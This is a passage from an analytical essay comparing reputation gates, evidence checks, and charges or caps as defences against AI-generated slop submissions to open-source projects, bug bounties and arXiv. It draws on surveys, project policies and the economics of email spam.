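The barrier to contributing can be very low, with no track record required. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes Vouch's guidance that people need only introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute to Hashimoto's projects. A maintainer can read an introduction in a minute, while a large pull request might take hours, so even this small step saves time if it deters people who would have submitted something and disappeared.

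But AI can write introductions too. To deter senders willing to generate one, Vouch depends on the threat of denouncing them, and the repeated-game condition suggests that this threat is weak when a sender can get back in with a new account and a new introduction. Projects can strengthen it by asking for more before they vouch, but that also puts off more genuine newcomers.

At launch, only people with permission to edit a project could vouch, and those they vouched for could not vouch for others. An update later that month, announced by Hashimoto, let projects name additional people who could vouch and let an organisation keep one list for all its projects. Letting more people vouch spreads the work of approving people, but also means more people can make a mistake.

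Projects can also read one another's lists, so that a contributor trusted by one project is automatically welcome in another. Hashimoto hopes this will grow into a "web of trust" across open source. It would spare newcomers from repeatedly introducing themselves, but it would also spread errors, since a maintainer who unfairly denounced someone could shut that person out of every project that reads the list.

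Hashimoto describes Vouch as experimental. No published figures appear to exist on how many pull requests it has closed, how many of those were worth merging, or how much time it has saved maintainers.

### The Node.js Signal rule

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, normally receives six or seven vulnerability reports a month, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up*. Between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026 it received more than 30, compared with three in the same period a year earlier. The security team could not keep up, and the project announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that reporters would need a Signal of at least 1.0.

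Signal is a researcher's average number of reputation points per closed report, as HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* explains. It runs from −10 to 7, and the platform calculates it only for people with more than three closed reports. These are the outcomes that matter most:

| How the project closes the report | Effect on Signal |
|---|---|
| Resolved | Counts as +7 |
| Not applicable | Counts as −5 |
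| Spam | Counts as −10 |
| Informative, duplicate or withdrawn by the reporter | Not counted |

A researcher with two resolved reports and two marked not applicable has a Signal of (7 + 7 − 5 − 5)/4 = 1.0. The Node.js threshold therefore roughly means that at least half of a researcher's counted reports were valid. If all the failures were spam, about 65% would have to be valid.

The score gives an established researcher something to lose. Someone with six resolved reports and four that were not applicable has a Signal of 2.2. One spam report would cut it to 1.1, and a second to 0.2, well below the threshold. For these rules, HackerOne counts only the previous 365 days, so older successes don't protect a researcher.

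Signal is also a rough measure. A maintainer who politely closes a weak report as "informative" leaves the sender's score unchanged, so the threshold works only if other projects label bad reports strictly. The severity of a finding doesn't affect the score. A researcher who found one critical flaw and had three other reports dismissed would score −2, while someone with a run of minor but valid findings would pass easily.

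According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, people below a programme's threshold normally get three trial reports, shared across all the programmes whose thresholds they miss. They get all three back after one successful report, or 90 days after using them up. The same page says that HackerOne used to call a threshold of 1.0 "Strict" and that 0.0 is the long-standing default.

At first Node.js also let new researchers submit a limited number of reports. On 19 February 2026 it withdrew that option and told anyone without a Signal to contact its security team through the OpenJS Foundation's Slack. Node.js' *Security Reporting* page still listed the rule in June 2026. A chat lets the team ask a question or two before anyone writes or reads a full report. But researchers earn Signal only from reports on HackerOne, so a newcomer who reports a real flaw to Node.js over Slack may not improve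 their score. They would have to earn Signal from a project with a lower threshold.

Node.js has published figures for the surge but apparently none for the months after the rule. It also has not said what share of the roughly 30 reports were valid, which would indicate how much time a gate could save. Even a sharp fall in HackerOne reports would be hard to interpret, because some reports would have moved to Slack.

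### arXiv endorsement

arXiv, an online archive where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post preprints, has long required endorsement for an author's first submission in a subject. For most academics this was a formality, since an email address from a recognised institution was usually enough. On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting the address alone. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, while people who have already posted in that section do not.

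Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to curb fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated, and to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) adds that rejection rates and the burden on staff had been rising. It also warns that endorsement makes entry harder for independent scholars and researchers at poorly connected institutions.

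To get a personal endorsement, an author starts a submission, receives a request from arXiv and forwards it to a suitable endorser. Endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks them either to know the author or to look at the paper, and to check that it belongs in the field, but they don't have to verify that it is correct. One endorsement is enough. arXiv can later revoke it or stop the endorser from endorsing others, so endorsers also have some standing to lose.

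Under arXiv's separate rule for mathematics, described on its *Math Endorsement* page, an author can still qualify automatically with both an institutional email address and a claim to an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor would usually pass, but an independent mathematician with the same publication would have to find an endorser.

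The system takes little work from arXiv because established researchers do the checking. The tighter rule probably sends those researchers more requests, so they now spend some of the time that arXiv saves.

Before-and-after figures exist for arXiv, but only for the number of papers. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026 (Kat Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026) and to about 42,000 that October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that submissions exceeded earlier trends most in mathematics. Monthly mathematics submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Their growth picked up sharply around March 2026, after arXiv had tightened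 its endorsement rule.

The stricter rule did not stop the growth, but these figures can't show whether it worked. Submissions might have risen even faster without it, particularly as AI agents capable of long research tasks had come out in late 2025. Contaldi's counts also closely match the papers in arXiv's public database, so they would largely exclude anyone who gave up for lack of an endorser. The rule was also meant to keep out unscientific papers, so a better test would compare rejection rates and moderators' workloads before and after January. arXiv does not appear to have published that comparison.

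Contaldi's breakdown of authors suggests one reason endorsement might have had little effect on volume. About two-thirds of the rise in mathematics came from a larger number of distinct authors, and the rest mostly from authors who posted more papers each. Some of the additional authors may be mathematicians who already had endorsement but had posted nothing the previous September. Others may be co-authors, who need endorsement only if they submit the paper themselves. Once an author has endorsement in a subject, the rule doesn't limit how many papers they submit. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting every submitter to two new papers a month, whatever their record.

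## The case for judging the submission

arXiv's endorsers vouch for an author without having to check that the paper is correct. Supporters of evidence checks would rather test the paper, patch or report and ignore who sent it. They would ask every sender for proof that a computer can check quickly, and have people read only what passes.

Reviewers can judge the submission itself because some claims are hard to establish but easy to confirm. An expert may need weeks to find a flaw in a widely used program, but running an exploit for it takes seconds. The same test applies to everyone, so reviewers read a first-time submitter's report with a working exploit before a well-known researcher's report of a hunch.

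### Exploits and tests

A security report claims that an attacker can make a program do something it should not. The reporter can demonstrate this with a proof of concept, which is a small program or file that makes it happen. The project runs it on an isolated machine, against a stated version of its software, and watches for the claimed result, such as a crash or leaked data. llama.cpp, a tool for running language models on ordinary computers, requires a working proof of concept with every security report, according to *To Ban or not to Ban?*

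For a bug fix, the sender supplies a test along with the change. The check then has three steps:

1. Software adds only the new test to the project's existing code. The test should fail, because the bug is still there.
2. Software adds the fix and runs the test again. This time it should pass.
3. Software runs the project's older tests, to see whether the fix has broken anything else.

Many projects already do the third step on every pull request through a system called continuous integration, so the first two add little work.

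If the new test passes on the old code, it is no evidence that the fix does anything. The data-processing project Apache Flink closes pull requests without review when they show signs of unrefined AI output, and those signs include "tests that do not exercise the change", as Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli report in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). Requiring new tests to fail on the old code would catch many such pull requests before anyone looked at them.

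The method suits bug fixes better than other changes. A test of a new feature fails on the old code simply because the feature isn't there yet. A refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, should leave every test result the same, so no test can fail before the change and pass after it. *You can contribute if you* found only one project among 209, the database DuckDB, whose AI policy explicitly separates bug fixes from features. DuckDB's reason is that a fix can be verified, while a feature calls for design judgement.

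Projects get stronger evidence by running a test themselves than by asking submitters for the results. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to paste in logs of tests run on their own machines, but an AI system can invent a log as easily as a description. One open-source mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* reported AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist.

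### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematics has the strictest way of checking evidence. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. Checking a proof this way takes computer time but doesn't require trusting the author.

In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, together with a Lean proof that such a sphere exists. An exotic sphere matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and a single example disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) reports that the papers list only OpenAI as author, and that the company labelled the release as raw research output with its review status unchecked. No named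 mathematician had put their reputation behind it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a public build in which Lean accepted the central theorem, so the main result did not depend on anyone's reputation.

The Lean proof covers only part of the release. OpenAI gave two separate arguments, and only the one based on monopoles, a concept from physics, has a Lean proof. The other builds on theory that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!", and invites readers to point their AI systems at a public project to write one. According to GeekRadar, the papers also state that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, a claim that Lean did not check.

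Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but a person still has to read them all and judge whether they match the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. The audit in Go Check Yourself starts with this question. Reading a statement and its definitions should take much less time than reading six papers, and the task is the same whoever wrote them.

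A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth reading. A journal that published everything with a Lean proof could avoid false theorems and still fill up with trivial ones.

### How good a check has to be

The example of 200 weekly security reports shows when a check finds more real flaws than a reputation gate. Of those reports, 16 are valid, and the maintainers have time to review 40. If they read only reports from known senders, they find 12 real flaws.

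Suppose the maintainers instead run a check on every report, and it passes 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, regardless of who sent them. On average, 14.4 valid and 18.4 invalid reports pass. The maintainers can read all 32.8, so they find 14.4 flaws. The table shows what happens if the check lets more invalid reports through.

| | Reports that pass the check | Valid reports found | Found from unknown senders |
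|---|---|---|---|
| Review only known senders | No check | 12 | 0 |
| Check passes 10% of invalid reports | 32.8 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Check passes 25% of invalid reports | 60.4 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| Check passes 50% of invalid reports | 106.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

Once more than 40 reports pass, the maintainers have to pick blindly among them. If the check passes a fraction *f* of invalid reports, they then find on average

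40 × 14.4/(14.4 + 184*f*)

real flaws. This equals 12 when *f* is about 0.18. The check therefore beats the gate only while it passes fewer than about 18% of invalid reports.

A check on the submission itself must also pass most of the valid reports. If it passes fewer than 75% of them, fewer than 12 reach the maintainers, and the reputation gate finds more, no matter how few invalid reports the check lets through.

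The 18% threshold depends on how reliable known senders are. If 20% of their reports were valid instead of 30%, the gate would find only 8 flaws, and the check would beat it as long as it passed no more than about 23% of invalid reports.

The calculation also assumes that software does the checking. If a person had to set up each exploit by hand, at ten minutes per report, checking all 200 would take about 33 hours, or as long as eight full reviews at four hours each. The maintainers would still find 13.9 flaws. If each check took more than about 15 minutes, they would do better with the gate.

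There appear to be no published figures on how many invalid reports get past real checks. *To Ban or not to Ban?* describes the rules of 67 projects but does not measure whether they work. Projects could find out by running a check for a month without acting on the results, reviewing a random sample of all reports, and comparing the reviewers' verdicts with the check's.

Even a perfect check cannot create reviewing time, so it would help little against a flood of mostly valid reports.

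### What reviewers say they prefer

Reviewers say they care much more about evidence than about profiles. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 respondents how much various signals would influence them when a newcomer sends an AI-written pull request. The table shows the share who rated each signal highly or extremely influential.

| Signal from the newcomer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Responds professionally to initial feedback | 82.4% |
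| Provides testing evidence beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Keeps the change to an appropriate scope | 77.8% |
| Responds to failed automated tests or bot comments | 71.5% |
| Has an active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| States an intention to contribute more | 21.3% |

Before they start reviewing an AI-written pull request, 66.5% of respondents require passing tests and 56.9% require a clear description, the two most common answers.

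These answers don't show that testing evidence is a better guide than a track record, because the question about signals concerned newcomers, who have no history with the project. Respondents were comparing test results with a general GitHub profile, which is much weaker evidence about a person than years of merged work. The sender also mattered in other answers, where 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

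Even when changes passed the automated tests, survey respondents were also less willing to accept AI-written ones than human-written ones without asking for more explanation. For low-risk tidying, 86.2% were likely to accept human-written changes and 73.6% AI-written ones. For refactors, the shares were 52.3% and 19.7%, the largest gap among the eight kinds of change in the survey. This may be because existing tests often miss subtle changes in behaviour, so reviewers rely more on the author's word that a refactor doesn't change how the code behaves.

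The gap probably overstates the effect of AI authorship. The questions about human-written changes always came first, which invited a comparison, and the questions about AI put more emphasis on explanation.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* also found more support for testing submissions than for vetting people. After interviewing 11 maintainers, the researchers listed 11 defences and asked 229 practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. Of the respondents, 73% were likely to tighten automated checks, 67% to make contributors show that they understand their changes, and only 39% to require verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. But 58% would use clues such as account age and submission size to flag risky submissions, so many may accept a sender's history as one factor among several.

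Respondents may favour tests partly because they are easy to adopt, even if endorsement would filter better. Most of the infrastructure for automated checks is already in place, while the researchers rate identity checks and endorsement as high-effort. They also warn that low-effort filters may disproportionately affect rough first attempts by genuine newcomers.

Both surveys recorded stated preferences, which can differ from practice. Only 12.6% of respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Yet closing pull requests with little or no review is the most common defence against slop in written project policies, making up 91 of the 188 measures that Hora and colleagues counted. Rahman's team suggests that individual reviewers may be more willing than overloaded projects to leave newcomers a way to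 contribute, or that respondents gave the answer that sounded better.

### What a passing check leaves open

Some tests prove nothing. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues complain of AI-written tests that use invented data or check things that could not be false. For instance, a test might replace the faulty component with a stand-in that always returns the right answer. Requiring the test to fail on the old code catches this, because the stand-in makes the test pass there too. The requirement would not catch a fix that works only for the exact input in the test. A maintainer can try other inputs, but that takes up the time the requirement was supposed to save.

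Some reviewers would match the evidence they require to the risk of the change. A third of the 171 usable suggestions for new team rules in the same survey were of this kind. Someone changing a database's structure, for example, might have to supply the results of a trial run and a plan for undoing the change. Such evidence is more informative than what a general demand for tests would produce, but a person has to interpret much of it.

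An exploit can work and still not concern security. Suppose a reporter shows that a program crashes when someone edits its configuration file in a certain way. The crash is real, but anyone able to edit that file could already do more damage, so the maintainers would treat it as an ordinary bug. If a quarter of the invalid reports in the running example were like this, they would still pass a check that stopped all the other invalid reports. The maintainers would then find 9.5 flaws, fewer than with the gate. A project can reduce the problem by publishing what it counts as a security flaw, although someone will still have to judge the unusual cases.

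Some real flaws are also hard to demonstrate. A researcher may notice a dangerous piece of code but be unable to build an exploit for it, and a rule like llama.cpp's would exclude that report. *To Ban or not to Ban?* acknowledges that such rules may filter out weaker but useful leads.

Ordinary bug reports pose a similar problem. *You can contribute if you* argues that tests can tell correct code from incorrect code, but that bug reports have no equivalent check, since an invented bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce it. Several projects that accept disclosed AI-written code, including the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, therefore prohibit AI-written bug descriptions. The paper probably overstates the difference between code and bug reports, because a reporter can often supply a short program that triggers the bug, which software can run just as it runs an exploit.

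A change can also work perfectly and still be unwanted. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complain of AI-generated pull requests of 1,000 lines that add unsolicited features. They require contributors to discuss significant changes and get approval first. PyTorch, a machine learning library, requires every pull request to have an associated issue that someone can act on. Software can check for a linked issue, so a project can use this kind of rule to block many unwanted changes automatically. Maintainers still have to read the proposals, but reading a paragraph takes less time than reviewing 1,000 lines of code.

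### What project policies ask for

No quick test can show that a change will be easy to maintain, or that anyone will help when it causes trouble a year later, so many projects combine tests with requirements for the contributor.

Hora and colleagues analysed 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. The most common condition, in 67.3% of policies, is a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the change and being able to explain it. Contributors must disclose their use of AI under 48.8% of the policies and are accountable for what they submit under 43.4%. Only 31.3% give any guidance on AI in issues, bug reports or security reports, although invalid security reports are especially laborious to investigate.

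These written policies give little evidence of how strictly maintainers enforce them. They also come from popular projects whose maintainers saw a need for AI rules, so smaller projects may handle the problem differently.

Disclosure helps a reviewer decide how closely to look, but it is not evidence that a change works. A contributor's understanding of the change is more informative. *You can contribute if you* identifies 34 projects that regulate AI use without banning it, all of which require contributors to understand their submissions. CloudNativePG, a tool for running databases, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer.

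Newcomers and veterans can equally meet a requirement to show that they understand a change, because it doesn't depend on their past contributions. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.6% of respondents would ask a newcomer suspected of sending a one-off AI-assisted change to demonstrate understanding before reviewing it. But somebody has to read the explanation, and AI can write that too, as Lamb found when review comments got instant AI replies. Asking for an explanation therefore saves less time than running a test, and the answer is easier to fake.

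Few written policies sort contributors by their record. Only 17 of the 209 projects in *You can contribute if you* explicitly distinguish new contributors from regular ones, and only 9 of the 188 measures that Hora and colleagues counted restrict new or outside contributors. More projects probably favour people they know without a written rule. The Linux kernel and curl, for example, have different expectations of established contributors in practice, although their policies make no formal distinction.

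## The case for charging or rationing senders

Charges and caps are meant to reduce the number of submissions, whereas reputation gates and evidence checks sort the ones that have already arrived. People who favour charges or caps argue that reviewers will stay overloaded as long as sending one more submission takes almost no money or effort.

Engineers and economists made the same argument about email spam two decades ago, and worked out in some detail which remedies could succeed.

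### The economics of spam

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites rough estimates that a thousand advertising letters cost $250 to $1,000 to produce and deliver, and that 2.15% of recipients respond. A million letters would therefore cost at least $250,000, whereas sending a million spam emails cost less than $80. The letters would bring in 21,500 responses at about $12 each, so an advertiser has good reason to write only to likely customers.

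A mailing makes money if

response rate × profit per sale > cost per message.

At $80 per million messages, each one costs 0.008 cents. If a sale makes a $50 profit, the spammer breaks even with one sale for every 625,000 messages. The other 624,999 recipients each lose a little time, and the spammer has no reason to care. Economists call this kind of loss to other people an externality.

Kanich and colleagues measured how often people respond to spam by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent it. They altered some of the instructions passing through the network so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. According to slides on *Spamalytics*, the largest campaign, for an online pharmacy, sent 347,590,389 emails over 19 days in spring 2008. Only 28 visitors reached the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million emails.

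At $80 per million, that campaign would have cost about $27,800, or nearly $1,000 per would-be buyer. A pharmacy order is unlikely to yield that much profit, so its operators probably paid far less than the going rate, perhaps because they controlled the hijacked machines themselves. The experiment covered only about 1.5% of Storm's output, so even this response rate could have produced a steady income.

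Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is probably higher because the harm estimate covers only the United States.

AI-written bounty claims can follow the same logic. If a report has a 2% chance of earning $100 and AI writes it for a few cents, the sender can expect to gain almost $2, while a maintainer may lose several hours. But unlike spammers, many people who send AI slop believe they are helping, and a charge may not deter someone who expects their submission to succeed.

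### Computational postage

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before sending each email. Someone writing a few emails a day would hardly notice the extra computing time, but a spammer would need many more computers.

In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number it picks. It runs these through a function that turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits, and tries new numbers until the string starts with enough zeros. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. A spammer cannot reuse an answer for other recipients, because each puzzle includes the recipient's address.

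Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first supposed that spammers bought their own computers, at about $1 per machine per day, and wanted another $1 per machine per day in profit. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. At that price, each machine would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in the required $2, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 2,000) to make spamming unprofitable.

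They then supposed that spammers used a million hijacked computers, which cost them nothing. Keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would limit each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most emails a machine could send in a day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
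| Legitimate users who would exceed the limit in a busy hour | 5% | 13% |

The average legitimate machine sent about 60 emails a day, well within either limit. But some people send far more than the average, and many switch on their computers only shortly before sending. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limits would have affected fewer than 2% of them when measured over the whole day, but up to 13% when measured by the hour. Even assuming that mailing lists would be exempt, Laurie and Clayton concluded that charging every sender the same was not viable.

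Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that senders need not all do the same amount of work. They cited industry research that more than 95% of email from previously unseen machines was malicious, and proposed requiring the most work from strangers. In the simpler of their two designs, a new sender's computer must work for 350 seconds on each of the first 14 emails. If a filter detects no spam among them, the requirement falls to 10 seconds per email. One detected spam message raises it to 350 again. An honest newcomer would spend about 82 minutes of computing time before the requirement dropped.

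In a 2007 follow-up, *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu simulated such a scheme with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds of computing time per message, and legitimate senders needed 52. At those rates, a computer running all day could send about 250 spam messages or 1,660 legitimate ones. Liu also considered a version in which known senders don't have to compute anything, while strangers must either compute for more than 400 seconds or find someone to introduce them.

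This reply defends postage by adding a reputation gate, though the gate charges newcomers instead of refusing them. It also relies on the filter. If maintainers had software that recognised 99% of AI slop and rarely made mistakes, they could use it as an evidence check and would have little need for postage.

Hopes for these schemes were once high. Clayton, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, recalls Bill Gates claiming around 2004 that spam would be dealt with within months. Liu acknowledged that few people had adopted computational postage by 2007, though the simulation assumed that everyone had.

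Requiring computing time would work even less well against AI slop, because a single submission can be worth much more to its sender than a single email. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, 346 seconds of computing costs about 0.4 cents. That is more than a spammer could earn from one email, but a bounty seeker who expects to gain $2 from a report would gladly pay it. To cost $2, a puzzle would have to occupy a computer for two days. That would be much harder for an honest reporter with one laptop than for a bounty seeker who could rent a hundred machines.

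### Refundable bonds

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed an "attention bond". The recipient sets an amount of money that a stranger must put at risk to send a first message, and the stranger gets it back if the message turns out to be worth reading. The three argue that an ordinary fee or tax can block valuable messages and still let harmful ones through.

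An earlier version of their paper, *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004), explains the idea behind the bond, which is that designers should pay less attention to the information in a message and more to what the sender knows. The sender of a security report usually knows whether they ran the exploit or pasted in an AI system's output, while a maintainer looking at two polished reports doesn't. A bond gives the sender a reason to act on that knowledge.

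Let *p* be the chance that a submission is valid, *V* what the sender gains if it is, and *B* the bond, which the sender loses if it is not. The sender can expect to gain

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*B*,

so submitting is worthwhile only if *p* is above *B*/(*V* + *B*). With a prize of 100 and a bond of 10, the threshold is about 9%. The table compares this bond with a fee of 10 that nobody gets back.

| Sender | Gain if valid | Chance of being valid | Expected result with a fee of 10 | Expected result with a bond of 10 |
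|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a promising finding | 100 | 50% | 40 | 45 |
| Bounty seeker who forwards AI output unread | 100 | 2% | −8 | −7.8 |
| User who wants a crash fixed | 2 | 95% | −8.1 | 1.4 |

The fee and the bond deter the bounty seeker about equally. Only the fee also drives away the user reporting the crash, who is almost certainly right but has little to gain.

Bonds can also bring in valid reports that a reputation gate would miss. In the running example of 200 weekly security reports, 4 of the 160 from unknown senders are valid. Suppose five of the unknown senders have tested their findings and three of those five reports are valid, so only one of the other 155 is. If all senders roughly know their chances, the bond keeps those 155 away. The maintainers then receive 45 reports, including the 40 from known senders, and 15 are valid. They have time for 40, and if they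 pick at random they find 13.3 real flaws on average, compared with 12 if they read only the reports from known senders.

This result depends on senders judging their chances correctly. Someone impressed by an AI system's confident prose may believe a report has a 50% chance when it has 2%. They would post the bond and lose 7.8 on average. Most people would presumably stop after a few losses, but a steady supply of first-time senders could keep the queue full.

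### Who can afford a bond, and who decides when it is lost

A $50 bond means little to a security company, but it could be a serious obstacle for a student in a poor country, even one with a valid report. Slow reviews make this worse, because a researcher with ten reports waiting would have $500 tied up, perhaps for months. A project could waive the bond for people who cannot afford it, but somebody would have to check who qualifies. If it waived the bond for people with a good record, only newcomers would pay.

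Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warns that hijacked computers could make attention bonds unworkable. A spammer who controls a victim's computer could presumably post bonds from the victim's account and lose nothing when recipients kept them.

Somebody also has to decide which submissions forfeit their bonds. If maintainers keep the money, they gain by calling a doubtful report invalid. Even honest reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly reject one valid report in five, the researcher in the table can still expect to gain 34 and will keep submitting, but the user with the crash now expects to lose about 0.9 and won't report it. Wrongful rejections therefore first drive away the people with the least to gain, including those who report problems out of goodwill.

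Reviewers could avoid such mistakes by taking the bond only in flagrant cases. But if they take it for only one invalid report in ten, the bounty seeker expects to gain about 1 and starts submitting again.

arXiv faces this choice with a penalty that costs authors their standing instead of money. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit a paper containing unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the AI system telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A standard this strict protects honest authors, but it misses a worthless paper whose references are all real. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule, but warned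 that it might be impossible to police at scale.

### When the prize is a reputation

A project that pays bounties can discourage speculative reports by paying less or, as curl did, ending the payments. It has much less control when senders want recognition. A merged pull request may help a student get a job, and a paper may help a researcher get promoted. Employers and universities provide these rewards, and reviewers cannot see how much a particular sender stands to gain.

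Suppose a merged change is worth 1,000 to someone looking for work. With a 2% chance of success and a bond of 10, they can expect to gain about 10, so they submit. Only a bond of more than 20 would deter them. If the project sets the bond high enough to deter the most ambitious senders, it will lose people who only want to fix something that annoys them.

Preprints are a harder problem because an author gets much of the reward as soon as the paper is online, and arXiv's moderators do not peer-review submissions. If a weak paper has a 90% chance of being posted, its author would risk a bond of up to nine times what the posting is worth to them. A bond would deter such authors only if someone later judged the quality of their papers, which would take expert time that is already scarce.

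### arXiv's cap

A cap on submissions can make use of what senders know about their findings without requiring payment or a verdict on quality. Suppose someone has ten possible findings, two with a 60% chance of being valid and eight with a 5% chance. If they send all ten, reviewers receive an average of 1.6 valid submissions, or 16% of the total. If they can send only two and choose the best pair, reviewers receive an average of 1.2 valid submissions, or 60%. Reviewers lose 0.4 valid submissions on average and have eight fewer reports to read. But a sender who can't tell the findings apart would pick two at random, so the valid share would stay at 16% on average and reviewers would receive fewer valid and invalid submissions.

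Boboris announced arXiv's October 2026 cap of two new papers a month, explaining that a practical limit once governed how quickly anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators only had to restrict the few people well above it. AI has put that limit in doubt. Boboris described the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

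The existing system was under strain. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number of volunteer moderators at about 300. September's 40,363 submissions therefore averaged about 135 per moderator. The same number of moderators would have had about 58 each in November 2022, when there were 17,271 papers. According to Boboris, September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or 22 for every 100 papers. Gooding (2026), writing for the security company Socket, reports that good papers were facing delays.

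The rules are simple, as a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon shows:

- The limit covers all subjects together.
- Papers that arXiv rejects count towards it.
- Papers that a co-author submits do not.
- Nobody may have more than three submissions in progress, a rule that dates from 2024.

Because rejected papers count toward the cap, it works a little like a bond. An author who uses one of two monthly places on a careless paper has only one left for a good one, whatever their income. But losing a place hardly matters to someone who had nothing else to submit.

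Applying the limit to everyone has been controversial, according to Gooding. Supporters of reputation gates object that it treats a researcher with a long record of sound work the same as someone who started using AI last month. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their high output. Cutts argues that publishing more slowly need not slow scientific progress, and might encourage researchers to post only what is worth reading. A limit of two papers a month still allows 24 a year, and an author who has more than two ready in a busy month can post the rest later. The delay matters more in fast-moving fields, where researchers compete to be first.

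The cap is also easy to avoid without breaking the rules. telescoper (2026), an astrophysicist's blog, points out that the cap applies to the person submitting, so large collaborations can have different members submit their papers. Four co-authors taking turns could post eight papers a month.

Total submissions rose about 4% from September to October, the cap's first month. They might have risen faster without the cap, but one month is too short to tell. Authors who planned to exceed the limit may also have found co-authors to submit for them.

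The source of the growth in submissions matters more in the long run. Boboris writes that submissions per author have risen sharply at open repositories, which a per-author cap can restrain. In mathematics, however, Contaldi attributed about two-thirds of the rise to more distinct authors. If ten thousand more people each post one paper, nobody reaches the cap, and moderators have ten thousand more papers to check.

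### Caps at other institutions

Several journals and conferences have introduced similar limits, according to Cutts. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, went further in August 2025 and indefinitely paused submissions to its general preprint server, OSF Preprints.

Funding agencies have the same problem with grant applications. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Some investigators had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI. An application with several principal investigators counts towards each one's limit, so colleagues cannot get around the limit by taking turns submitting, as they can on arXiv. The agency can enforce this because applicants have to name the project's leaders.

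GitHub lets each project choose its own limits. By February 2026, maintainers could accept pull requests only from existing collaborators, turn them off, or temporarily restrict what certain users could do. GitHub made these controls optional because restrictions can do the most harm to first-time contributors acting in good faith. Projects can now also limit pull requests per user, and in October 2026 GitHub added exemptions based on account age or previously merged work.

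The exemptions address the main complaint about a uniform cap. A maintainer's most productive colleague may need ten changes open at once, and a limit of two would waste that person's time without protecting anyone. But exempting known contributors turns the cap into a mild reputation gate, much like Liu and Camp's lower postage for trusted senders. It is milder than a gate such as Vouch because a stranger can still submit one or two changes without permission.

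Merged work is a more informative basis for an exemption than an old account, because it shows that a reviewer once found the contributor's code acceptable. An old account shows only that somebody registered it long ago, and a sender can get one by waiting.

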